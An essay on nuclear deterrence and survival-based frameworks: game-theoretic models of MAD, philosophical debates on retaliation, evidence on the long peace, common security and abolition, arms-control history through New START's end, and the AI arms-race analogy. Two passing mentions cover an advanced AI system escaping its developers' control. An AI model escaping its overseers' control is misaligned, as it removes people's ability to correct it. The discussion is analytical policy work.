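# Deterrence and Survival-Based Frameworks in Nuclear and AI Arms Competition

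## What deterrence and survival-based frameworks claim

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. The United States and the Soviet Union built their nuclear strategies on it, and nuclear-armed states still rely on it. Almost since the first bomb, critics of deterrence have argued for restraint based on joint survival, the idea that neither rival can be secure for long unless the other is too. They start from the fact that all the rivals are prone to error. Both ideas are now part of the debate about advanced AI, where states and firms compete for a technology that might harm all of them at once. The two camps disagree about whether a shared interest in survival can restrain rivals who make mistakes, or whether only the fear of punishment can.

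### Deterrence by retaliation

The standard account of nuclear deterrence owes much to Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, he defined "assured destruction" as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A state has second-strike capability when it has nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara wrote that these forces had to prevent a massive surprise attack and keep a local war from growing into a general nuclear one, even in a crisis where the alternatives to striking looked bad.

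Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear stability, adds that each side must recognise that both have this capability. This recognition is necessary because a capability cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it.

MAD is an example of an equilibrium, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains as an outcome where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. If one state strikes first, the other's surviving forces retaliate and destroy the attacker's cities, so the attacker would have done better not to strike. The same is true for the other state. This works well as long as a first strike cannot much weaken retaliation. If a first strike could weaken retaliation without preventing it, both sides would still prefer peace, but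 a state that thought war was coming would rather strike first than second. Stability would then depend on what each side expects the other to do.

### Two games of restraint

Game theorists describe the choice between restraint and arming with two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. In both tables, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Higher numbers are better.

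| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by showing restraint. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by showing restraint. B has the same payoffs, so both arm and get 2 each. This is the only equilibrium when they play once.

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, an older name from Rousseau's story about hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to states. Each state's first choice is for all to cooperate and disarm. Its second is to be armed while others are not, its third is an arms competition, and its last is to be disarmed among armed rivals.

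| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here restraint is A's best choice if and only if A expects restraint from B. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria. The more A stands to lose from being exploited, the surer it has to be of B's restraint. If we read the payoffs as quantities and not just as a ranking, A should restrain once it puts the chance of B's restraint above one half. If A's payoff from being exploited is −5 instead of 1, that chance has to exceed seven in eight. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the main force behind the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

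In a prisoner's dilemma, a deterrent threat can make arming against a restrained rival less attractive than mutual restraint. If arming is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, an expected punishment of 2 lowers the payoff from arming to 2, which turns the game into a trust dilemma. Proponents of survival-based frameworks can argue that the game is a trust dilemma even without the punishment, because 4 overstates what arming is worth. A state that gains the upper hand this year must still live beside a frightened, armed neighbour, with a risk of war for as long as both exist. If they are right, the rivals have misread the game by counting payoffs over too short a period, and they lack assurance. But restraint without a threat behind it invites exploitation if they are wrong.

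### What makes a framework survival-based

The label "survival-based framework" covers several proposals that do not form a single school or share a founding text. Their proponents disagree about weapons, institutions and even whose survival they mean. But they all put long-term survival ahead of prevailing in the present crisis. They assess risk over decades or centuries, long enough for a small annual risk to add up to a large one. They also base restraint on shared interest rather than on threats, as deterrence does.

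Deterrence and survival-based frameworks differ mainly in their time horizon and source of restraint, rather than in their aim. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, points out that supporters of deterrence and of disarmament both take survival as their goal and disagree only about the means. A defender of deterrence can sincerely say that nuclear weapons are why the great powers have survived.

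One nuclear proposal came from the Palme Commission, whose 1982 report called for "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction", a phrase the project Common Security 2022 still quotes. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, set out a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, develops that idea for nuclear politics and thinks it probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons. He concedes that it will fail unless states come to see it as part of their own national security.

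The AI proposals are newer. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* distinguishes deterrence from racing. States that deter each other from building advanced AI slow each other down, though they threaten military escalation in doing so.

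| | Deterrence | Survival-based frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What each side maximises | Its own security, crisis by crisis | The chance that both sides still exist in the distant future |
| Reason and error | Leaders weigh costs well enough to stop in time | Everyone errs eventually, so restraint has to outlast errors |
| What it needs from weapons | Forces that survive a first strike and can retaliate | Less dependence on retaliation, through cuts, abolition or defences |
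| What counts as failure | An attack, or a surrender to threats | Any catastrophe, including one that nobody chose |

### The ways in which actors are imperfect

The contrast was less sharp in practice than the table suggests. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, an official paper on McNamara's views, acknowledged that deterrence might fail "by accident or miscalculation" and called for forces that could then limit the damage. Both camps accept that actors are imperfect, which here means that decision-makers are subject to error, misperception, accident, poor information or internal conflict. They disagree about how many of these failings a threat can affect.

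Deterrence cannot prevent technical accidents, such as a warning system reporting missiles where there are none or an AI slipping out of its developers' control, because they do not result from anyone weighing costs and benefits. Fear of retaliation may still steady the people who have to respond. In cases of misperception, leaders do make a choice, but they base it on false beliefs. Before the First World War, British ministers saw the German navy as a weapon aimed at Britain. As Jervis notes, they often overlooked that their own navy held German colonies and trade hostage. Threats can make this kind of error worse. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as the Americans viewed Soviet forces.

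Organisations also fail, often by dropping an option before it reaches the people who decide. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built railways, and concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Even when leaders do see the option of restraint, a military-industrial lobby that values arms for their own sake makes it harder for a government that would otherwise choose it. Reckless leaders accept risks that others would refuse. A careful leader is only a partial remedy, since no government can bind its successors.

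These problems create difficulties for both deterrence and restraint. In the stag hunt, all the hunters lose the stag if even one misunderstands the situation or gives in to the temptation to chase a rabbit. Jervis adds that merely voicing the suspicion that someone will defect makes others more likely to do so. A survival-based framework therefore needs enough margin for error that a state can survive being cheated once or misreading a signal.

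### Survival of what

A government survives if it stays in power, a state if it keeps its sovereignty, a population if its people live, and humanity if the species lasts. Some of these can survive when others don't. A state can surrender and cease to exist while its people live on, and a government might survive in shelters during a war that kills most of its citizens.

Official nuclear doctrine is mostly about protecting the state. According to Considine, the United States and France would use nuclear weapons to defend "vital interests" and Russia to protect its sovereignty or territorial integrity, while Britain refers to its "way of life". In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not conclude whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when the "very survival of a State" was at stake. Sears and Lewis-Jones focus on protecting humanity instead. This changes which risks make sense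 to take. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* describes rational actors who are 99 percent sure to lose a war and would rather run a one-in-ten risk of wiping out humanity. That choice can make sense for someone protecting a state, but not for someone protecting humanity.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

The frameworks concern two kinds of future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *From AGI to ASI (2026)* requires the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This variation matters for deterrence because a threat has to be tied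 to an event that both sides can recognise, such as a nuclear test, and the arrival of AGI may not be such an event.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. These works describe both as dual-use technologies with society-wide risks, and compare the great-power rivalry over AI to the Cold War. Nuclear strategy also provides a developed vocabulary for stability and restraint.

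AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. Nuclear weapons have one use, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, so giving it up, or even slowing it down, means losing far more. Trained models are also harder for inspectors to count than missiles and silos, because they are software that their owners can copy. Researchers who want something countable have turned to the advanced chips that train the models, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than uranium, and controls on them do little once a finished model has leaked. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private firms do most AI development. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger.

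*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* treats nuclear policy as "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control. That may be fair for particular weapons, but the parallel with AGI is too weak to support it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* more accurately calls the comparison with superintelligence imperfect. Hatz defends a looser use of the comparison, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

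The deepest difference may lie in the payoffs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* compares a nuclear first strike with the launch of an AGI. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the strike succeeds, $D$ the damage if it fails and $I$ an upfront cost of acting. The prize that would just justify striking is

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Under deterrence, the worse a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it will start one. In the model of the AGI race, there is no second strike to fear, and a state that waits suffers the same ruin as the leader if the leader's system escapes control. The cost of that disaster, $D$, is therefore the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels, and even a far worse disaster would not change the threshold for launching. This holds only if the rival goes ahead. If both states hold back, neither bears $D$,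 so its size matters again.

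## The case for deterrence, and the problem of carrying out the threat

### How little fear is enough

The strength of nuclear deterrence lies in the gap between what an attack could win and what retaliation would cost. Suppose that an attack would gain a state 10 and retaliation would cost it 1,000. If $p$ is the chance of retaliation, the state can expect

$$10 - 1000p$$

from attacking, and zero from leaving things as they are. Attack stops paying once retaliation is about 1 percent likely. An attacker who is 98 percent sure that the victim will not strike back should still expect to lose 10.

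This calculation is the core of the case for deterrence. Each rival only has to give the other enough reason to fear ruin, even if they distrust or dislike each other or disagree about who is in the right. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who praised the effects of nuclear weapons more than most, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that leaders in a conventional war are unsure whether they will win, whereas leaders who face nuclear weapons are unsure whether they will survive. He thought the mere possibility of retaliation would hold them back. Schelling (1980), the economist whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960 and shaped much of the theory, did not rely on good intentions either. *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015) reconstructs his reasoning that second-strike forces would leave neither side with an interest in attacking, even if both had the preferences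 of an aggressor. Jervis also valued such forces because they let a state be secure without making its rival insecure, which eases the security dilemma.

Deterrence can also work when the attacker makes large errors. If the attacker overrates the prize tenfold, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from 1 to 10 percent, which a well-armed victim can probably still exceed. If it also underrates the damage tenfold, it weighs a gain of 100 against a loss of 100, and only certain retaliation would deter it.

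The 1 percent figure applies only if the alternative to attacking is peace. Suppose leaders believe there is a 30 percent chance that the rival will soon attack them, causing a loss of 1,000, and that striking first would prevent it. Waiting is then worth −300, and attacking looks better unless the chance of retaliation is above 31 percent. Deterrence therefore has less margin for error in a crisis than in calm times.

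### Why retaliation looks pointless once it is due

The sum takes the chance of retaliation as given. But the victim chooses whether to retaliate only after the attack has happened. Suppose it has already lost 1,000. Retaliating cannot bring its cities back, and further strikes and fallout may add another 50 to its losses. In the table, the first number is the rival's payoff and the second is the victim's.

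| | Victim would retaliate | Victim would not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rival attacks | −990, −1,050 | 10, −1,000 |

MAD relies on an equilibrium in which a plan to retaliate keeps the peace. The rival would lose 990 by attacking, and the victim gains nothing by dropping the plan while no attack comes. If the rival did attack, however, the victim would do better by not retaliating, since −1,000 is better than −1,050. A rival that knows this will attack and gain 10. Game theorists rule out such plans with a stricter standard called subgame perfection, which requires each step of a plan to be the best choice when the time comes to take it. With these payoffs, the plan to retaliate fails that standard.

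The problem is worst for a state that cares only about its own survival. Its wish to survive gives it a good reason not to attack, but no reason to retaliate after an attack. In a 1979 passage that Amadae quotes, Jervis wrote that MAD would not work among totally rational people, because a state that expects retaliation must assume that the other side is less than rational. According to Amadae, critics of Schelling's defence of MAD argued that retaliation would be immoral because it would kill civilians to no purpose, that this made the threat of retaliation hard to believe, and that carrying out the threat would be irrational because it could no longer serve the interests of the state that had made it.

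### Intending what one would have no reason to do

A state might reply that it sincerely intends to retaliate, and that its rival knows this. Several philosophers asked whether a rational agent could form such an intention. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely threatening to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The nation knows that if the threat failed, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka argued that with so much at stake, the nation would be right to form the intention, even though it would be wrong to act on it.

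Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate. A rational intention has to rest on the agent's own view of the reasons for acting, and this agent knows that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive, so pledging to retaliate is not enough. It could acquire the intention only by becoming morally worse, for instance through a re-education programme that taught it to put retribution above innocent lives. Kavka also considered agents that are already partly corrupt and already intend to retaliate, and suggested that the nuclear powers might be examples. It could be wrong for such agents to reform. This is a problem for the view that a state should give up its threats simply because carrying them out would be monstrous. He conceded that few real situations would fit his description exactly, since a bluff usually has some chance of working.

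The same difficulty arises without any moral element in Kavka's 1983 "toxin puzzle". A donor offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next day, which would make them ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by morning they have no reason to drink the toxin. A person who knows this the night before will struggle to intend to drink it.

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued the opposite, that a state that rationally adopts a plan of retaliation is also rational to carry it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the steps. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Intending to retaliate is rational because it is the best way to prevent an attack, so retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh remarks that this looks at first like inferring that something is true because it would be useful if it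 were. He also reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that is harder to answer. The best disposition is retaliatory before an attack but non-retaliatory after one, so even an agent that chooses dispositions instead of single acts should switch, and an enemy can foresee the switch.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence but kept the idea that it can be rational to stick to a plan. He used the example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The first farmer assures the second that if he gets help with his harvest, he will return it. Once he has been helped, returning it would only make him worse off, and he is about to retire to Florida, so his reputation does not matter. Gauthier thought he should still return it, because he would end up better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. Carrying out a failed threat does not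 pass the same test, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if he had never made it.

A policy of making threats can sometimes be rational even when a single threat would not be. A firm that always punishes price-cutting may lose money by punishing one competitor but still gain overall because it has deterred other price cuts. But no state could gain enough from its past threats to make up for its own destruction. Gauthier concluded that "a rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat".

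This asymmetry between assurances and threats should appeal to proponents of survival-based frameworks, but it gives them only limited help. Gauthier also considered a risky assurance, with an 80 percent chance of a payoff of 8 and a 20 percent chance of nothing, where going it alone would bring a certain 5. The average is 6.4, so the assurance seems worth giving. When the agent gets nothing, though, honouring the assurance leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so by the same test he should break his word. In the example, an assurance with that exception is too weak to win the other person's help. A general policy of giving assurances can solve the problem when the losses are modest, but not for a promise of nuclear restraint that could turn out as ruinous as a failed threat.

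David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. He saw no contradiction, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States practised it. After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country was left, how many enemy missiles remained unfired or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless, but nobody could know that. Leaders therefore need only intend a counterattack that might do some good, and Lewis argued that even one aimed solely at unfired missiles would be terrible enough to deter.

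This is the most convincing of the philosophical answers, because it fits the 1 percent calculation. Kavka's argument is about a victim who knows that retaliation would be pointless. To risk a strike, an attacker would have to be about 99 percent sure that a real government, in chaos and with little information, would reach the same conclusion and not retaliate. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure. The answer would be much weaker if an attacker could find and destroy nearly all the victim's weapons, a worry that advances in AI have revived.

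### Leaving something to chance

Threats are less credible in disputes over smaller stakes. Few would believe that a state would accept its own destruction to defend a distant city or an ally's border. Drèze (2025), in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path*, recalls that the United States under President Eisenhower had a policy of "massive retaliation" against provocations. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the war plans, remembered one estimate of 600 million deaths. The threat lost credibility as the Soviet Union became able to strike back. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed the main remedies open to someone who would be harmed by carrying out his own threat. He can bind himself irrevocably, stake something that he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

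Schelling's remedy was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown everyone, his companion will not believe him, but she will worry if he starts rocking the boat, because it might tip over. A state does something similar when it raises the alert level of its forces or stops another country's ships at sea, because each step adds to the risk that events will get out of control.

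How much risk a state should accept depends on what it has at stake. Let $w$ be the value of prevailing, $s$ the value of backing down and $d$ the value of disaster. If running a risk $r$ of disaster would otherwise ensure that the state prevails, the risk is worth running as long as

$$r \le \frac{w-s}{w-d}$$

If prevailing is worth 10, backing down −10 and disaster −990, a side will accept up to a 2 percent risk of disaster rather than back down. A rival that would lose nothing by backing down but is otherwise in the same position will accept only 1 percent. If both sides know these limits, the rival backs down at the start and no crisis develops.

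Robert Powell, a political scientist, collected his formal models of this contest in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In these models, states take turns, and each can back down, launch an all-out attack, or escalate, which raises the risk that the crisis will run out of control. Because escalation makes destruction more likely but not certain, a rational state can carry out a threat to escalate. The outcome depends on what each state knows about how much risk the other will accept. When neither is sure, both may escalate in the hope that the other will quit first, and the state that will accept less risk sometimes wins. In Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a state that uses more force improves its chances of winning the local conflict but makes escalation to nuclear war more likely.

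These models solve the logical problem by making deterrence depend on some chance of catastrophe. Drèze objects that Schelling set aside the ethics of rocking a boat full of people who have no part in the quarrel. He adds that a tactic that is good for one player must be good for the other, so both will rock the boat. Repeated crises compound the risk, so a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in each would become about 18 percent over ten.

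He also doubts that anyone can calculate the risk during a crisis, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports him. According to Drèze, Schelling argued at the time that Soviet nuclear warheads were probably not yet in place on the island, which strengthened the case for attacking it. In fact, many warheads were there and ready for launch. In the example above, the difference between a 1 percent and a 2 percent limit decides who wins, but President Kennedy's advisers could not have measured the risk nearly that precisely.

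### Taking the decision away from leaders

If leaders might not retaliate after an attack, a state can arrange in advance for someone or something else to do it. Kavka mentions people known to be determined to punish an attacker and machines programmed to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, thought that Gauthier's 1984 argument made sense only if a precommitment of this kind made retaliation certain.

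Governments have taken steps to allow retaliation even if their leaders are dead or unreachable. Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. Once leaders had activated it, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had failed. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else knows the instructions, which may well be not to fire, but by the 1 percent calculation an attacker's uncertainty about them is enough to deter an attack.

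A doomsday machine cannot deter anyone if its owner keeps it secret, as Dr. Strangelove points out in the film that Drèze takes as his starting point. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. The system may have mainly benefited Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch hastily on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation could follow even after their deaths.

Full automation would add little to deterrence. A rival that sees a 20 percent chance of retaliation already expects to lose 190 by attacking. Raising the chance to 100 percent would make the expected loss much larger, but this rival was already deterred. An automated system might also retaliate after a false alarm, and warning systems have produced false alarms before. A state that wants to survive should prefer a likely response from people who can doubt a warning to a certain response from a machine, unless it has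 reason to think its rivals badly misjudge the stakes.

### Threats that are rational to carry out

Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, consider the classical theory flawed both logically and empirically. They call it inconsistent because its proponents expect leaders to be rational when considering an attack but to act irrationally after suffering one. Classical theorists often modelled a nuclear confrontation as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. A driver with those preferences cannot believably threaten to crash. In perfect deterrence theory, a threat is credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out. The threat must also be capable, meaning that carrying it out would leave the attacker worse off than if it had not attacked.

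This amounts to changing one number in the table above. Suppose retaliation would destroy missiles the attacker had not yet fired, saving the victim 50 instead of costing it 50. The victim would then end up at −950 if it retaliated and −1,000 if it did not. The rival can foresee that the victim will retaliate, so it holds back, and the plan to retaliate is now subgame perfect. When the two sides are unsure of each other's preferences, the models of Zagare and Kilgour allow for deterrence, bluffing and attack. The theory also gives a reason to doubt that ever larger arsenals make peace safer, because once a threat would hurt enough to deter, making war more destructive for both sides can only make the threat harder to believe.

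The theory removes the inconsistency, but leaders still have to prefer retaliating. A state could plausibly prefer a limited war to submission, but all-out nuclear retaliation, which MAD depends on, is the hardest case. American planners tried to make retaliation worth carrying out. In January 1974 President Nixon signed a directive that called for limited nuclear options and for holding some vital Soviet targets in reserve, so that Soviet leaders would still have something to lose. In 1980 President Carter went further with Presidential Directive 59, which prepared the United States to fight a prolonged nuclear war.

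Carter had entered office hoping for disarmament. Amadae argues that his conscience was part of the problem, since nobody could believe he would order retaliation that served only to kill millions of Soviet citizens. The historian Brian Auten thinks Carter's team changed course because it came to understand the strategic facts. Amadae instead attributes the change to the influence of James Schlesinger, who had been defence secretary when Nixon signed the earlier directive. On either account, the new policy made retaliation more believable only if leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. The policy also carried a risk, because weapons accurate enough to make retaliation useful can also make a first strike look useful.

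### The peace since 1945

Defenders of deterrence can answer these doubts by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a war against each other. The great powers have avoided direct war since 1945, except when American and Chinese forces fought in Korea, before China had nuclear weapons.

Researchers have tested whether nuclear weapons explain this. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller noted that the earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an implausible figure. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference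 in the likelihood of war. Nuclear weapons may still have an effect, because there have been so few nuclear-armed pairs and so few wars that a single case, such as the 1999 war between India and Pakistan, can change the result.

The long peace since the Second World War may not even be unusual. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset examined wars between 1823 and 2003 and found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from a long lull.

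By a rough calculation, 81 years without a war between nuclear-armed great powers are only weak evidence that the yearly chance of one was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100. The chance of 81 peaceful years would have been 92 percent at the lower figure and 44 percent at the higher, so the peace only doubles the odds in favour of the lower figure. It is much stronger evidence against a yearly chance as high as 5 percent, which would have made the chance of 81 peaceful years less than 2 percent.

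Even if the risk was low, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. As Zagare and Kilgour note, nuclear weapons arrived just as the world split between two superpowers, and classical theorists credited the peace to both. The peace has outlasted that split, which suggests it didn't require two superpowers. But memories of the world wars, trade and settled borders in Europe may also have helped, and nobody knows how often Soviet or American leaders would have attacked without the threat of retaliation. Luck probably played a part too. McNamara believed that the world had come very close to nuclear war three times during his seven years in office.

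In the past, the prospect of a ruinous war was not enough to keep the peace. Zagare and Kilgour note that Norman Angell argued in 1910 that war had become too costly, shortly before the First World War. Drèze cites the earlier example of Ivan Bloch, who thought that the magazine rifle had made war suicidal and therefore impossible. A defender of deterrence can fairly reply that many leaders in 1914 still hoped for a quick victory, whereas the effects of a nuclear attack on cities are much harder to overlook.

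Nuclear weapons have not prevented limited attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel was widely thought to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers had some reason to think they would not face nuclear retaliation, and they were right. But such judgements can lead to overconfidence. After India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, some in India claimed that their country had exposed Pakistan's "nuclear bluff" and could now strike whenever it liked. Drèze replied that the idea that India could safely call Pakistan's bluff contradicted the Indian defence minister's claim that Pakistan was too irresponsible to be trusted with nuclear weapons.

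## Joint survival and missile defence as replacements for nuclear threats

Under deterrence, a state's survival depends on its rival's decisions, and on the rival's warning systems and commanders working as they should. Critics of deterrence have proposed two alternatives. Rivals could agree on limits that make them all safer, and perhaps eventually abolish nuclear weapons. Or a state could build missile defences so that most of its people would survive an attack.

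### Security that rivals have to share

The argument for cooperation starts from the security dilemma. Suppose a state buys 100 accurate missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour sees that the missiles could destroy its own forces on the ground, but cannot tell that fear motivated the purchase. It buys 100 missiles too, or puts its forces on higher alert, which looks to the first state like proof that it was right to worry. Both have now spent money and have less time to think in a crisis. This can happen even if neither wanted a war.

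The Palme Commission, led by former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, brought together politicians from both sides of the Cold War, including Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, an adviser to the Soviet leadership. Its 1982 report introduced the term "common security" for the idea behind joint survival. The commission concluded that states could obtain security "only through cooperative undertakings", according to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a volume of conference papers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

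The commission wanted states to show restraint, stop pursuing military superiority, reduce their weapons, and keep arms talks separate from their other disputes. More concretely, it proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip extending 150 kilometres on either side of the border between the two alliances in Central Europe. Advancing tanks could have overrun weapons that close to the border, which would have put commanders under pressure to fire them early, and removing them would have given both sides more time to decide.

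Other supporters of common security wanted to redesign armies so that they could defend territory but not seize it. An army with many anti-tank weapons and minefields but few tanks and little bridging equipment can resist an invasion but would struggle to launch one. This idea follows from Jervis's 1978 article, which argued that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a large step in this direction in December 1988, when he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Two years later, a treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe.

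All these measures depend on verification. It is meant to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond, which is a lower standard than detecting every violation. The warning time needed depends on how much an undetected weapon could achieve, and that changes as arsenals shrink.

### Abolition

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, made the best-known case for abolishing nuclear weapons. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he argued that a nuclear war might end the human species, and that nobody has the right to run that risk for the sake of a state. He thought at the time that abolition would require a political revolution, since sovereign states settle their worst disputes by war.

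Two years later, in *The Abolition*, Schell proposed a plan that sovereign states might accept. They would destroy their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. A state would gain little by breaking the agreement, because others would rearm within weeks or months. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence". He also wanted to make conventional forces more defensive and to allow defences against missiles and aircraft, as protection against a small hidden stockpile. His plan keeps a threat of retaliation but puts a long delay between a decision and a catastrophe. If a false alarm led a state to start rebuilding its weapons, its leaders could still stop when they discovered the mistake.

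The Common Security 2022 report, which trade unions and peace organisations produced for the Palme report's fortieth anniversary, also makes nuclear disarmament a condition of common security. Its six principles extend to human rights and the regulation of new military technologies such as AI. Its more immediate recommendations include talks on strategic stability between the United States and Russia, a strategic dialogue between the United States and China, and UN peace conferences every three years. The report declares that deterrence has "categorically failed to achieve peace and stability", which is a stronger claim than the evidence on the long peace supports.

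Russia invaded Ukraine while the report was in preparation, and the report describes the invasion as a breakdown of common security. Many others concluded instead that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous, because Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that its borders would be respected. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so it is far from clear that it could have used them to deter Russia. Even so, the invasion has made it harder to persuade any state to give up nuclear weapons in return for security assurances.

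A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### From the Geneva summit to the end of New START

The most successful period of cooperation began at Geneva in November 1985, when US President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. They also agreed not to seek military superiority, which was close to the commission's language. At Reykjavik in October 1986, they nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

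In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles worried both sides because some could reach their targets in around ten minutes. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, and each country stationed a team outside one of the other's missile factories. Further treaties limited long-range weapons, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today.

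The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and replied that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. China, which had never signed the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, which gave the United States another reason to leave. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

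That left New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025, Russia proposed that both countries keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The United States did not respond, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump wrote that day that he would rather have experts work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The association said in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) that no negotiations on a new treaty were under way.

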